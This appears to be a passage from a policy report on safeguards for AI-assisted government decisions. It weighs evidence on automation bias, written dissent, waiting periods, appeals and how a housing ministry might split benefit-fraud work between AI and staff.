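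Having a reviewer record her judgement before she sees the AI's can protect her independence. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared this with showing the AI's opinion first, in a trial with 70 physicians. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent and those who judged first scored 82 percent, compared with 75 percent without AI. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Judging first also took 92 seconds longer per case among participants who followed the instructions.

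Wang and Kuang (2026) report in *Beyond One User and One Model* that when people evaluated software usability, early AI suggestions led to confirmation bias, while later ones helped them check their work.

Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice does not stop people from abandoning it either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts first judged on their own whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above a threshold. In 560 assessments with AI, its advice led them to correct 29 wrong judgements and overturn 38 right ones. Time pressure did not make them overturn right judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

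Recording a judgement first is therefore useful mainly because the record shows how often officials change their minds and whether the changes are improvements. It also lets an agency send disagreements to a third person. In Chanda's study, only one of the physician and the AI was right in about 30 percent of cases, so an agency with similar results would have to review nearly a third of its files again. That is probably too expensive for routine approvals but reasonable before taking away someone's income.

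The AI must not see the official's answer either. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's view. But in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had seen them and 3 percent of the time when it had not.

### Separate advisors and written dissent

One possible safeguard is to give separate bodies separate advisors, so that a ministry and its auditor, for example, use different AI systems. The closest evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw a general accuracy figure for ChatGPT and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on three models from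 different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial cannot separate the effect of the rating from that of the accuracy figure. It was also an easy test for the other models, because they would not be expected to share errors that researchers had planted in ChatGPT's advice. But different models share many of the errors that arise naturally. Using separate systems also means more contracts and more conflicting advice to resolve. If an auditor can have only one kind of independence, separate access to the original records is probably more valuable than a different model.

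Written dissent helps only if disagreeing is easier than staying silent. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes Avola, a tool that recommends decisions to caseworkers. A participant from a civil society group suggested that caseworkers might be short of time and have to write a report whenever they departed from its recommendation. The scenario was hypothetical, but it shows how a procedure can discourage dissent even when caseworkers have the final say.

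The opposite arrangement would let a caseworker object in two sentences and require whoever overruled her to answer in writing. The evidence for this is indirect and comes mainly from Swiss councils that had to give reasons for refusing citizenship. Answering every objection takes managers' time, and they could use AI to write empty replies. The agency could limit both problems by requiring answers only to factual objections and sending unresolved ones to an auditor.

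### Waiting periods and appeals

The law professor Brett Frischmann and Susan Benesch of Harvard University argue for "friction-in-design", deliberately building delays or obstacles into digital systems. They suggest the law could require such friction regardless of content, much as it can regulate the time, place and manner of speech. In Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, Frischmann explains that this friction is meant to give people time to think for themselves, find alternatives and consider the consequences. He compares it to speed bumps, which belong on some residential streets but not on highways.

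The analogy is sensible, but it doesn't show how much harm a delay would prevent. Applying the same delay to every government decision would slow the restoration of a payment as much as its removal, so a waiting period protects people better if it applies only to acts that are hard to undo.

Among these safeguards, appeals have the best supporting evidence, though it comes from cases without modern AI. The Swiss results suggest that the prospect of reversal makes officials more careful, and Robodebt shows the danger of correcting errors only for people who appeal. A tribunal that finds a rule unlawful should therefore be able to suspend it for everyone. A mistaken ruling could halt a useful programme, so the government needs a quick way to challenge such rulings.

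Public review before a system starts could help people who would never appeal. Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing, show that any human oversight works, and get public approval before using it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes how Missouri officials released a new Medicaid eligibility algorithm for public review before adopting it. After the switch, legal services were still helping people who had lost benefits, so the review evidently did not remove the need for individual help, though the algorithm might have been worse without it.

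### Cutting off a benefit

The housing ministry could automate much of its search for fraud without letting software stop payments on its own. The table shows one way to divide the work.

| Step | What AI could do | What should stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the databases | All of it | Nothing |
| Test the rule | Choose a random sample in each region | Staff check the facts with households |
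| Contact a household | Write, translate and send reminders | A person who can pause the case |
| Decide whether to stop payment | Summarise the file after the caseworker records a view | The caseworker's decision, based on the household's evidence |
| Stop the payment | Carry it out after a waiting period | An official outside the fraud unit can halt all stoppages |
| Restore a payment | All of it, at once | Nothing |
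| Hear an appeal | Help the household prepare | A tribunal with its own access to records |

Testing the rule is the safeguard that takes the least effort. If one in ten mismatches in a region is innocent, checking 20 households gives an 88 percent chance of finding at least one innocent mismatch, and checking 60 gives a 99.8 percent chance. The sample must be random. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, and staff who see only the cases that the software rates as uncertain will miss the mistakes it rates as certain.

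Flagging a household for review requires much less certainty than stopping its payments. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food benefits, assumes that 80 percent of AI flags point to real errors. That is accurate enough to decide which files staff should open. If the housing ministry stopped payments based on equally accurate flags, 200 of every 1,000 flagged households would lose money they were owed.

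The same figure can be used to judge when a waiting period is worthwhile. Suppose the ministry waits a month before stopping 1,000 payments, and the 800 households that are not entitled to the money each keep one more payment. If the ministry cannot recover those payments, the wait costs 800 payments. Suppose wrongly stopping a payment does harm worth five payments, because some families fall behind on rent. If all 200 entitled households use the month to correct the mistake, the wait prevents harm worth 1,000 payments, which is more than it costs. If only half of them respond, it prevents harm worth 500 payments, which is less than it costs. The ministry would then do better to spend money on reaching entitled households than to give up the wait or add another month.
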